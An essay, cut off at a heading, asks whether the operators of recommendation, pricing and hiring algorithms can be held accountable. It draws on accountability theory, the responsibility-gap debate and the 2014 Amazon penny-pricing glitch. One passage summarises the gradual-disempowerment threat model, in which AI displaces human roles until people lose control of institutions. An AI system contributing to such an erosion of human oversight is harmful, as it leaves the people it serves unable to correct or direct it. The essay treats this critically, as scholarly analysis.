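# Do recommendation and commerce algorithms lack an accountable operator?

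## The claim that no one is at the controls, and how to test it

Recommendation and commerce algorithms are programs that choose, rank, price and buy things online. A recommender system selects and ranks posts, videos or goods for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do next. Repricing software changes a seller's prices automatically, often in response to rivals' prices. A shopping agent searches, compares and buys on a customer's behalf. Designers usually give such a program an objective, a quantity to maximise, such as predicted clicks, watch time or profit. The program then handles far more cases than any staff could check individually. The system's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change or stop it.

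Some writers hold that the largest recommendation and commerce algorithms no longer have an operator in any sense that matters. If they are right, this affects blame, compensation and regulation, which all need a responsible party. But these writers tend to state the claim as a slogan, and it is not obvious what would show it to be true or false.

### Dyson's argument

The historian of science George Dyson (2019) makes the claim in its purest form in *Childhood's End*, an essay for the website Edge. He starts from the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a number can either represent something or make the machine do something. In his account, programmers controlled the machines at first because they wrote the instructions. Then computers multiplied until people could no longer write instructions fast enough, code began to copy itself, and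 machines began to supply instructions to other machines. Dyson writes that there is now more code than ever, but it is hard to find anyone with "their hands on the wheel".

The middle of the essay relies on a distinction between digital and analog computing. A digital computer works through coded steps on discrete numbers and tolerates no error. An analog computer processes continuous quantities, such as a voltage or the frequency of pulses, and has no program; what it does depends on how its parts connect. Dyson says nature stores genes digitally but uses analog computing for intelligence and control, and he thinks the big internet companies have come to work in a similar way. They build with digital computers, but the whole network treats streams of bits as a vacuum tube treats streams of electrons, so a search for the controlling line of code would miss how the network operates.

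He then reaches his conclusion through three examples. A search engine began as a model of human knowledge and now "defines human meaning". A social network began as a model of who knows whom and has become the thing it modelled. If enough drivers follow the same live traffic map, the map controls the traffic it reports, "with no central model except the traffic itself". The sentence "No one is at the controls" appears in the middle of this passage.

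A few lines later Dyson says that we fool ourselves if we imagine individuals, or individual algorithms, in control behind the curtain. In the next sentence he says that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. Both claims can be true if the gatekeepers are the companies, which Dyson calls "hybrid organizations", and "no one" means no individual person. They can also both be true if the gatekeepers control access and terms without determining any particular result, much as the owner of a toll road does not steer the cars. On either reading, Dyson concedes more than his famous sentence suggests, because an organisation that rules by controlling information looks a lot like an operator.

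Dyson's conclusion also does not follow from his opening premise, which describes only one way to control a machine, by writing its instructions. People can also control a machine by choosing its objective, limiting what the program may do, or switching it off. The company behind a traffic map does not decide any driver's route, but it could withdraw the map tomorrow or alter it to keep cars off a residential street. To support the strong claim, Dyson would need a case in which a company tried to change its own system and could not, and he offers none. His essay does not name any company. Two days later, the journalist Nick Bilton put Dyson's sentence into a headline about Facebook and Amazon, and he named Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos among the people whom such systems had made rich.

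Hal Hodson's *No one in control* (2015), a feature for *New Scientist*, makes a more modest argument than Dyson's, which came four years later. It opens with a software glitch that priced goods on Amazon at a penny each for an hour in December 2014, then turns to search results, mortgages, visas and prison sentences. Hodson sees nothing inherently mysterious in an algorithm, which is a set of instructions for getting something done. He thinks problems begin when people nest or combine algorithms and run them on real-world data. Companies keep most of these algorithms secret, and sometimes even the developers don't know what the algorithms are doing. Aniko Hannak of Northeastern University found that Google personalised about 12 per cent of searches, a figure Google's own engineers had never measured.

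That example is evidence against Hodson's title. The engineers lacked the figure because they had not looked, and an outsider who did look found it. The researchers in the article mostly complain of a shortage of inspectors. "Who are the watchdogs", asks Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan. The obstacles Hodson lists are legal and commercial. Terms of use forbid outsiders to probe a service, a US computer-fraud statute may make the probing a crime, and companies wish to keep proprietary methods from competitors. It could be bad for companies to run systems that no outsider may examine, but those systems would still have people at the controls.

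### Four things the claim can mean

Between them, Dyson and Hodson make "no one in control" cover at least four different claims:

- no human approves each output;
- no human understands the system;
- no human can stop or change it;
- no one answers for it.

No item on this list implies the next. A company can run a program that nobody there fully understands and still switch it off. A court can order a company to pay for damage that the company had no way to stop once it began. The later items don't imply the earlier ones either. A firm might approve every output by hand, understand all of it, and still answer to nobody because no court or regulator has the power to question it.

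Practically every system of this sort acts without human approval, which is the reason for building them. Hodson's mortgage example shows that someone can still be held responsible. Between 2000 and 2007, US lenders such as Countrywide Home Loans and DeepGreen used automated online applications to grant home loans at an unprecedented rate, many of them high-risk and, in Hodson's words, "without human oversight". Baltimore, Los Angeles and other cities later accused banks including Wells Fargo and Bank of America of sub-prime lending that fell hardest on minority borrowers, and the banks paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle. Hodson adds that the algorithms' share of the blame remains unclear, and that the banks' way of choosing whom to sell to may not have been new. The case is therefore weak evidence about what the software did, but it does show that the cities still had someone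 to pursue after lending was automated.

An operator may understand a program only partly, or be able to stop it only partly, and stopping it also depends on acting in time. In another of Hodson's cases, the US State Department used a program to pick green card lottery winners at random, and a bug made it pick only people who had applied on the first day. The authorities didn't stop the program in time, but they were able to rescind the visas. An operator can't always undo a program's effects once goods have shipped or a price has misled a buyer.

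### Answering, paying and being at fault

Whether the banks in the mortgage cases answered for their lending or only paid depends on what accountability means. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much later research on algorithms has borrowed his definition. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but his definition is not limited to public bodies.

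Under Bovens's definition, a press release does not count as accountability, because a forum must be able to question the actor. Sharing information voluntarily does not count either, because the actor must face possible consequences. These need not be fines, and the forum need not impose them. An ombudsman who can only expose and recommend may still get results if a parliament takes up the findings. Bovens also separates accountability from transparency, since documents can be public without anyone in particular scrutinising them. *Transparent to whom* similarly concludes that no one can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Accountability is also narrower than control, since a law that forbids a practice directs a company's conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain it.

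Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, note that Lindberg, a rival theorist, is deeply critical of Bovens's version. They quote a definition of Lindberg's in which the forum may punish the actor for failing to inform or explain. A platform that explained fully and frankly that it had chosen a harmful objective would have met that obligation, but Bovens's forum could still condemn the choice and penalise it. Bovens's version fits the present question better, since people who ask who is in charge of a feed or a price usually want more than an explanation.

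Applied to software, the definition has to cover several actors at once. Wieringa (2020) did this in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, a review of 242 articles. In her definition, as Poechhacker and Kacianka quote it, decision-makers, developers and users must each explain and justify their own part, at different stages of the system's life, to forums inside and outside the organisation. A forum may ask about one component or the whole system. Deborah Johnson, a specialist in applied ethics, makes a compatible argument that public debate dwells on algorithms and their opacity, when accountability is a social practice made up of actors, forums and shared norms.

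The problem of many hands arises when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, making it hard to blame any one of them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) show how machine learning aggravates this problem. Some people frame the task and collect the data, others choose a type of model, others train it and pick the best-scoring version, and others monitor it in use. Many of the parts, including pre-trained models, come from outside firms. A harmful bias could enter at any of these stages and grow at the next. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing harms through pre-trained parts as a solvable technical problem.

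Bovens saw the same difficulty in government offices, where conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He described how a forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor and hold it to account for the collective result, without first establishing which official did what. Courts routinely do this with corporations. This addresses much of Dyson's worry, because the forum can question the organisation even when no individual is guilty. But it leaves some unfairness or vagueness inside the organisation, so Bovens thinks individual accountability is morally superior when it comes to punishment.

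Liability differs from accountability. According to Cooper and colleagues, accountable parties step forward to answer for a harm, while liable parties step forward to compensate for it. The two often coincide, but under strict liability the law makes a party pay without proof of fault, usually because that party was best placed to prevent the harm. In the philosophical tradition that Cooper and colleagues follow, blame requires both causation and fault. A company can therefore be liable for a harm it isn't to blame for, and it may owe nothing for a harm it is to blame for if no law covers it. The mortgage settlements show liability, or at least the threat of it, more clearly than accountability, because a party that settles can pay without a court ruling on its conduct.

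Moral responsibility requires more than liability does. On most of the accounts surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a person must have had some causal control over the outcome, must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and must have acted freely. Some philosophers argue that systems which learn create a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody meets these conditions. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?"), describe a more practical gap, which arises because organisations often adopt decision software without settling who is responsible for which part of it. They add that employees who work with such software should not be assigned more responsibility than their practical power to decide. Under this rule, a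 clerk who cannot overrule the program should not be blamed for it, and the question of responsibility passes to whoever bought the program and ordered its use.

It is convenient for an operator if people believe that "no one is in control". In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the 2022 paper with Cooper, listed the computer as scapegoat among the barriers to accountability, because people who have found a machine to blame tend to stop looking for the humans behind it. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. She also listed "ownership without liability", in which the software industry claims strong property rights in its products while its licence terms disclaim responsibility for what they do.

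### Three kinds of opacity

Much of the slogan's appeal comes from opacity, meaning that a system's workings are hidden from the people it affects. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as search engines, spam filters, targeted advertising and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code and publishing it would tell them little. The third comes from machine learning and the scale at which it works. Training fits a model to so much data that even someone who can read the code and has full access may struggle to explain a particular result.

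The three forms of opacity differ in who doesn't understand the system. Secrecy hides it from outsiders, but the company knows what it has built, and a court order or an auditor can end the secrecy. With technical illiteracy, the engineers understand the system, and an expert can act for everyone else. Only the opacity of machine learning affects the people who built the system, so only that form supports the claim that no human understands it. The forms can also occur together, and to a judge, a trade secret looks the same as a model no one can understand. US judges have used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the program calculated them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly because the program was proprietary.

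Even the makers of these systems do not fully understand them. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment with tumour-detection models in which changing only the order of the training examples produced surprisingly large differences in performance. Adensamer and colleagues cite fieldwork among professionals who use algorithmic models, which found transparency doubtful at best even for them. But an engineer who cannot explain why a system showed one video to one person may still know exactly what the system maximises, and can measure how it affects a million people. Hannak's 12 per cent figure came from this kind of measurement, which required no insight into any single search.

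### The four questions

So the slogan needs breaking up before anyone can test it on a real feed or a real price. Four questions do this.

- **Who set the goal?** A company can choose what a program maximises without approving a single output. If it chose clicks and got clickbait, the result may have surprised it, but the choice was still its own.
- **Who could know what the system did?** The word is "could" because, as the Google engineers found, people may lack knowledge that was there for the measuring. The question covers outsiders too, and whether secrecy kept them from finding out.
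- **Who could change or stop it?** This includes how quickly they could act, and whether they could undo what had already happened. A "no one" here would bear Dyson out.
- **Who had to answer for it?** An answer in Bovens's sense needs a forum with the power to question, judge and impose consequences. Compensation alone establishes liability, and a voluntary statement establishes neither.

A system that has an operator by the first three tests still lacks an accountable one if nobody has the power to hold that operator to account.

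## Whether self-learning systems leave no one responsible

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the problem that a system can be opaque even to its makers. Matthias argued that machines that keep learning after release will sometimes do harm for which nobody is responsible. He counted programs that filter web documents among these machines, so his argument covers recommender systems.

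### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave and, through the operating manual, transfers control of it to whoever runs it. If the device behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Occasionally neither is at fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Society blames no one and shares the loss.

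Learning machines, in his view, make this exception far more common. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that they could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. Nobody who makes or runs a machine that learns in use can fully predict or control what it will do.
3. Such machines will make mistakes, and some of the mistakes will do harm.
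4. So for some harms, no one is responsible.

He supports the second premise by describing how the programmer's role has shrunk. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights spread across the whole network, so its trainer can only infer what it has learned by testing it. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error while in use, so what it has learned keeps changing after any test. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. Software agents also act out of their makers' sight, so a fault may go unnoticed for a long time.

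Reinforcement learning also supports the third premise, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias imagines a 90-floor tower whose lifts must learn that there is a conference on the 34th floor this week and unlearn it the next. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait. He also thinks society cannot give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs.

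Nissenbaum warned about a cruder version of this defence in 1996. Cooper and colleagues recall that her barriers to accountability included "bugs", developers' habit of denying responsibility for software errors by calling them unavoidable. Matthias's version of the excuse is more principled, because some errors really are unavoidable in a system that learns by making them.

### Whether responsibility needs knowledge and control

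Matthias says in a footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, including liability. But his first premise is plausible for blame and false for the duty to compensate, as strict liability shows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) instead split the gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm in advance. A learning system might open one of these gaps without opening the others.

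The hardest case is answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that this duty requires neither fault nor foresight. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the parents may demand an answer from the driver, who is answerable if he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Most people would find it callous if the driver shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him, and Kiener thinks a duty to answer best explains that reaction. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver neither endorses hitting pedestrians nor has any reason to drive differently.

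Kiener admits that the answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed". That would be a thin answer from a company, but someone entitled to an answer can go on to ask what the company did, which soon leads to how it tested the product and what it set the software to maximise. Kiener's account is weaker on the duty to guard against the harm. Everyone agrees that a driver must try not to hit pedestrians, but people strongly disagree about whether a company that recommends videos must guard against what viewers do afterwards. Kiener's account yields an answerable party only once that is settled.

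### How much control the makers keep

Matthias describes the lift's software as minimising overall waiting time. The average wait can be low even when one wait is very long, if enough others are short. This objective therefore permits results like the executive's half-hour wait. The engineers could have penalised long waits more heavily, or added a fixed rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes, without predicting who would be waiting or on which floor.

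Another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, shows the same kind of control. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms for healthy people. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best he could and is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knew of the limitation beforehand. That may well excuse the programmer from blame, but somebody decided which patients would bear the errors, and a patient could reasonably ask them to defend that decision.

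Matthias anticipates an appeal to statistics. He writes that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against a particular error, and so does not answer the question of responsibility. He has a point about a single executive stranded by a lift. His argument is much less convincing for a system that makes the same sort of choice millions of times a day, because people usually object to how often such a system goes wrong. If a company can measure how often its feed recommends fraudulent investments, and can lower the figure, it controls what people are complaining about. The owner of a self-learning pricing program is in a similar position, since it can see its own prices.

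Matthias argues that humans cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or acts too quickly. This is true of approving each action, but an operator can still review the actions afterwards. Such reviews work when harm builds slowly or recurs, but not when one fast mistake does all the damage. In those cases, the main thing left to question is the decision to deploy the system.

Matthias concedes in another footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts if the manual failed to warn of the dangers, but he calls this a different point. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, think it deserves more attention. They return to his example of a robot toy that learns a new gait to save its battery and injures a child. Suppose the manufacturer never fully tested whether the toy could knock over a toddler. It did not need to foresee the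 new gait to know that it was selling something heavy, mobile and unpredictable to families with small children, and the unpredictability was itself a reason to be careful.

Matthias also suggests that there may have been no safer system to sell. This defence is stronger for a Mars rover, which has to steer itself because signals from Earth take too long to arrive, than for software that approves advertisements. A company could usually pay people to approve them instead, but prefers not to because of the cost.

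A self-learning system can cause a freak accident even when a careful maker has given it a sensible objective, fixed limits and working checks. Nobody is to blame in that case, but blameless accidents also happen without self-learning, as with the rover in the sandstorm.

### Organisations and the problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government. He rejected the two easy solutions of holding the most senior official responsible for everything or holding the whole group responsible, because both ignore what particular people did. Nissenbaum later applied the problem to software.

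Many hands and Matthias's gap call for different remedies. In Matthias's cases nobody has enough knowledge or control, whereas with many hands several people each have some, and each can blame the others. Kiener thinks this creates an abundance of responsibility. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds a car up when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road, and Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, though neither fault alone would have caused it. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in denying that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people contribute. On this view, Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, although a person who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to do so.

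This is sound as ethics, but a victim who is allowed to question twenty people could get twenty partial explanations. Heilbrunn (2026) develops this objection in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. He separates accountability from auditability, the ability to reconstruct how an organisation reached a decision. In his recruitment example, the data scientist, software supplier, recruiter and compliance officer can each document their own step, but none can account for the rejection as a whole. Heilbrunn claims that as firms get better at auditing decisions, it becomes harder to find anyone who can answer for those decisions.

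His cases are invented illustrations, so they cannot establish a trend. He also looks for an individual who can answer, whereas Bovens's forum can question the firm. The firm's representative can explain why it bought the software and what it told its recruiters to do with the scores, even if that representative did not personally reject the applicant.

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can be morally responsible in its own right. Rubel and colleagues leave the question open, but observe that people resent companies and that it seems plausible to attribute reasons to groups. If a company's responsibility is only that of its members, then the members must account for what the company does.

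The replies to Matthias rescue different things:

| Reply | Blame | Answerability | Duty to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone chose to release an unpredictable system | Yes, if the release was careless | Yes, for the decision to release | Where the law requires care, or makes the seller pay regardless |
| Someone controls the objective, limits and monitoring | Yes, for harmful patterns left uncorrected; rarely for a freak event | Yes, for those choices | Helps a victim to show negligence |
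| The organisation is responsible as a whole | Disputed | Yes, if a forum can question it | Yes; courts do this routinely |
| Whoever caused a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer (Kiener) | No | Yes, even without fault | Not by itself |

The organisational reply works best when all the contributors belong to one organisation. When they don't, the parties can agree beforehand who will be responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports a proposal that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous weapons do. It also notes that some makers of self-driving cars have pledged to take responsibility for accidents. Such a promise can oblige someone to answer for the harm and pay for it, but it can't make that person guilty of anything.

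### How institutions produce a missing operator

Several writers argue that when a victim or a court discovers that no one is responsible, institutions have often brought this about themselves.

Rubel and colleagues call one way of evading responsibility "agency laundering", by analogy with money laundering. People launder their agency when they are responsible for some matter, give another person or process a causal part in it, and present that person or process as neutral or reliable. This hides how much they caused themselves, so they fail to account properly for what happened. In the first example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee certain to vote for abolition, and tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. A head who delegated out of a real commitment to departmental democracy would not be laundering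 agency, even if the vote was just as predictable, because the head would only have to explain the choice to delegate.

In the clearest case involving software, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2017 that Facebook's advertising system let buyers target a category of users called "Jew hater". The software had compiled the category from what people typed into their profiles. It had a little over 2,000 members, too few for an effective campaign, so the system suggested others to add. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, responded that Facebook "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues believe her, but they object that her statement directs attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's reasons for letting it run with so little supervision, which saved the company labour costs. They add that Facebook's promise to fix the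 problem showed that the problem was within its control. The promise does not show that Facebook knew about the category beforehand, but Facebook could have found it, since ProPublica's reporters did so through the ordinary system for buying advertisements.

Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when riders outnumber drivers, is a subtler case. Uber used its app to tell drivers when a surge was likely. Drivers who responded added to the supply, which could end the surge before they earned anything from it. "We are not setting the price," said Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder. "The market is setting the price." But Uber had written the fare rules and sent the messages. Uber also reminded drivers about their earnings targets. Rubel and colleagues do not count these reminders as laundering, because Uber openly described them as a way to keep people driving, but the reminders might still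 be manipulative.

On this view, claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a form of laundering, as when a toymaker says it could not have expected an injury because machine learning is opaque. The view leaves open whether genuine gaps exist. A company has given an account if it truthfully says that nobody could have foreseen the harm and also hands over its test results and its reasons for releasing the product. The charge of laundering therefore depends on what the company leaves out.

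The public may accept a company's attempt to shift responsibility onto its algorithm. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed algorithms that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They worry that people will blame software even more if it explains its outputs, because it will appear to have reasons of its own. But people who blame an algorithm in a survey may also blame the company.

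Institutions can also push blame onto a person, whom automation researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the larger system and those who built it.

In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) examines legal responsibility for automated systems. He cites studies in which drivers of partly automated cars took around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in most emergencies. The driver's presence reassures the public and ensures that a specific person is liable after an accident. EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Based partly on conversations with people who know the work, Wagner believes that guards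 in practice follow an algorithm's suggestions about whom to search. They remain personally liable for mistakes. Facebook's contract moderators get a few seconds per item, and a second algorithm checks their decisions for consistency.

Wagner calls such arrangements quasi-automation, meaning that a person merely rubber-stamps what the software produces. He suggests seven things to look at:

- how much time the person has;
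- how well qualified they are;
- how much legal liability they carry;
- what support they receive;
- whether they must adapt to the system or it was designed to serve them;
- whether they see all the relevant information;
- whether they have the authority to overrule the system and regularly do so.

Wagner's test, surprisingly, treats an operator's heavy liability as a sign that the employer put them there to carry it. The test matters in law because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has special safeguards for fully automated decisions, which a company could try to escape by adding a human who approves everything. The European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

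Wagner proposes treating both the human and the machine as responsible for a decision, instead of assuming that only one of them is at fault. But his list suggests that the employer is responsible, because the employer decides how much time, training, information and authority the reviewer gets. A program can neither justify itself to a forum nor pay damages. The aviation rules he admires fit this reading better, since they protect front-line staff from punishment for acts in keeping with their training and experience. The court decisions he cites also focus on the organisation's liability.

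Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that institutions say either that the software acted alone, as Air Canada claimed of its chatbot, or that a human made the decision, depending on which account suits them. The main example is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software and got none. Workday says that its software only evaluates qualifications and that the employer chooses. Montgomery answers that human reviewers see the recommendation without the reasoning behind it, and cites a 2010 research review which found that people, including experts, tend to scrutinise automated outputs less than their own judgement.

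Air Canada disowned its own chatbot, while Workday, a supplier, points to its customers. The article therefore shows that companies use both excuses, but it gives no case of one institution switching between them. Neither excuse has succeeded so far. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible, and on 22 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco let Mobley's disability and civil-rights claims proceed, though he may still lose. The same judge had earlier accepted that a supplier can share liability when an employer hands part of its hiring to the supplier's tools. If that view holds, the applicant may be able to pursue both the employer and the supplier.

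### Effects that no single operator controls

Even if every feed, map and pricing program had an operator who was fully accountable for it, their combined effects could still be outside anyone's control. Dyson's traffic example supports this point better than it supports a point about any one company. If one map company keeps its drivers off a residential street and its rivals don't, its customers may switch to those rivals. The company would then lose business, and the street would stay full.

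When many people within one firm contribute to an outcome, a forum can at least question the firm. Here the contributors do not all belong to one organisation, and each may be acting reasonably given what the others do.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, buy, vote and fight. As AI takes over more of these roles, that dependence weakens. Competition pushes firms and governments to adopt AI anyway, because those that hold back fall behind. As people lose influence in one area, they become less able to resist losing it in others. They could end up with little say over the institutions they live under, even if no machine seized power and no one chose that result.

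One reply is that "cannot afford to withdraw" means withdrawing would be expensive. A company that stays for that reason is still making a choice, and people can ask it to defend that choice. The reply is weaker where withdrawing would ruin the company and help nobody.

A better reply is that a company loses less by withdrawing if its competitors withdraw too. One map company cannot keep traffic off the street, but a city can close it to through traffic, and a legislature can bind all the competitors at once. So a government may be able to control the combined effect even when no company can. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will last, because states compete too, and a state that draws its revenue from automated industry has less need to please its citizens. Their forecast rests on conceptual argument, not on a measured case of a state losing its power to regulate in this way.

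Combined effects that nobody controls also existed long before software. Nobody sets the world price of wheat, for example. The authors reply that older systems ran on human participation, which people could withhold. Their argument is therefore stronger for an economy in which machines do most of the work and buying than for today's feeds and online shops, which still earn nothing unless people watch and buy.

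### Algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher raises an objection that would apply even if the systems worked well and someone was firmly in control of them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he asks whether government by algorithm, or "algocracy", can be legitimate, meaning whether people have good reason to accept its authority. He draws on an old argument against rule by experts, which holds that even if experts would decide better than voters, public decisions should come from a procedure that the people they bind can understand and take part in. On this view, decisions that rest on algorithms too complex for those people to understand fail that condition, however accurate the algorithms may be.

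Danaher is pessimistic about both resisting such systems and accommodating them. Resisting them could mean giving up real improvements in the quality of decisions. Accommodating them would mean finding ways for people to keep up with the systems or check them, and he doubts that this would restore meaningful participation.

Citizens already accept procedures they do not understand, such as the approval of medicines, but the officials who approve a medicine can give reasons that a court can test. The comparison is a fair defence of algorithms only when someone can justify their results in the same way. Two American cases from Rubel and colleagues show the difference. Houston's school district used scores from a program called EVAAS to decide which teachers to dismiss, although in practice nobody could audit the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program's estimate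 of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but required them to support the sentence with independent reasons. A defendant in Wisconsin can dispute those reasons without understanding the program. This safeguard depends on the judge having the time and the will to think independently, which Wagner's border guards mostly lack.

Danaher's argument concerns public decisions. A shop doesn't need a democratic mandate to rank its products, and its customers can go elsewhere. The worry about legitimacy applies to a private company only to the extent that people depend on it for something like work or news and have no practical way to leave.

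## Automated selling and pricing on Amazon

Amazon sells goods itself and runs a marketplace where independent traders sell theirs. Software sets many of the prices for both, but companies direct it to very different degrees. In December 2014 a program sold traders' stock for a penny, which nobody had wanted. By then Amazon was deliberately handing its retail staff's decisions to software. The US government also alleges that Amazon repeatedly switched another program on and off to raise prices without attracting attention.

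### The penny sales of December 2014

RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, supplied repricing software to traders on Amazon's British site. At about 7 pm on Friday 12 December 2014, the software began sending Amazon the wrong prices, and shoppers bought video games and mobile phones for as little as a penny. The company's website had called the service "risk free and safe in every way", according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Hodson opened his article with this incident.

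Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* pointed out that the software should never have gone below the minimum price a trader had set, but that this safeguard somehow failed. RepricerExpress was sending correct prices again within about an hour, but the wrong prices already on Amazon took longer to fix. At 21:33 the company told customers that it was still looking for the cause, at 23:08 that it was restoring their original prices, and early on Saturday that it had largely finished.

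Four parties stood in the chain, and each could stop a different part of it.

| Party | What it could stop | What it stood to lose or gain |
|---|---|---|
| RepricerExpress | The wrong prices, at their source | Its customers' trust, and possibly compensation |
| Trader | Orders it packed and sent itself | Stock, shipping fees and good reviews |
| Amazon | Any order that had not yet left | Its fees on the orders it cancelled |
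| Buyer | Only their own purchase | A bargain if the goods had left, otherwise nothing |

Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of the orders. Whether a trader could stop the rest depended largely on whose warehouse held the goods. Many traders pay Amazon to store and ship their stock, and at that time of year most of those orders shipped quickly. Shmuli Goldberg, marketing director of the competing firm Feedvisor, said in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* that Amazon usually lets a trader cancel an order that has not shipped. If the order has shipped, he said, the buyer usually keeps the goods, and the trader loses the stock and still pays Amazon for shipping it. ABC7 reported that Judith Blackford, who ran a fancy-dress company, asked Amazon to cancel her penny orders and kept receiving new ones.

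The games retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that it had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. In *As vendors count the cost of the Amazon 1p glitch*, Palmer describes receiving an order from one customer for 59 phones, worth £1,500 in all. Another trader claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours and expected to be bankrupt by January. When sellers cancelled orders, disappointed buyers left one-star reviews. One trader said some sellers had already lost the "Buy Box", the prominent spot for a product's default offer, because of the bad feedback.

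Richard Lloyd of the consumer group Which? explained that retailers don't usually have to honour an obvious pricing mistake, and that under some companies' terms no contract exists until the goods leave. Traders who shipped their own orders therefore had time to notice a mistake and a legal right to refuse the sale. If they used Amazon's warehouse instead, their goods could be shipped before anyone looked at the price, and they could lose that right.

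Blackford said, "Surely someone has to be accountable for this." South China Morning Post's *Amazon refuses to compensate retailers over 1p price glitch* reported that Amazon told traders to ask the software company about compensation, then emailed them that "as of now" it would not reimburse them. RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, apologised and promised to investigate. When EcommerceBytes asked him whether traders would bear the whole loss on shipped orders, he said he did not yet have every answer. City A.M.'s *Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p* reported that some traders pooled money to hire a lawyer. A barrister acting for one of them warned that money lost on completed orders would be hard to recover.

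Palmer insisted that none of this was Amazon's fault, and the software error certainly wasn't. But Amazon already had rules for spotting prices that looked like errors, and it let traders opt out of them. It also knew the danger. In 2012 a fault at another repricing service had reportedly affected 100 merchants in the same way. A week before the penny sales, Amazon had told traders that it would end the blanket opt-out on 14 January 2015. From then on, a trader would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would take down any listing that its default rules flagged. So Amazon could limit this kind of accident across its whole British marketplace, but its change was due to take effect about five weeks too late to limit this one.

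Doherty advised traders to keep Amazon's price alerts switched on. That is fair criticism of traders who had turned them off for convenience, but his own company had told those traders that its service was risk-free.

The traders had set the goal of staying competitive above a minimum price. Anyone looking at the site could see that something had gone wrong, though the cause was still unknown days later. People stopped the sales, but some goods had already shipped. The supplier's emails and apologies were voluntary, so they fall short of accountability in Bovens's sense. To get more, a trader that had just lost much of its Christmas stock would have had to find the money for a lawsuit.

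### A $23 million book about flies

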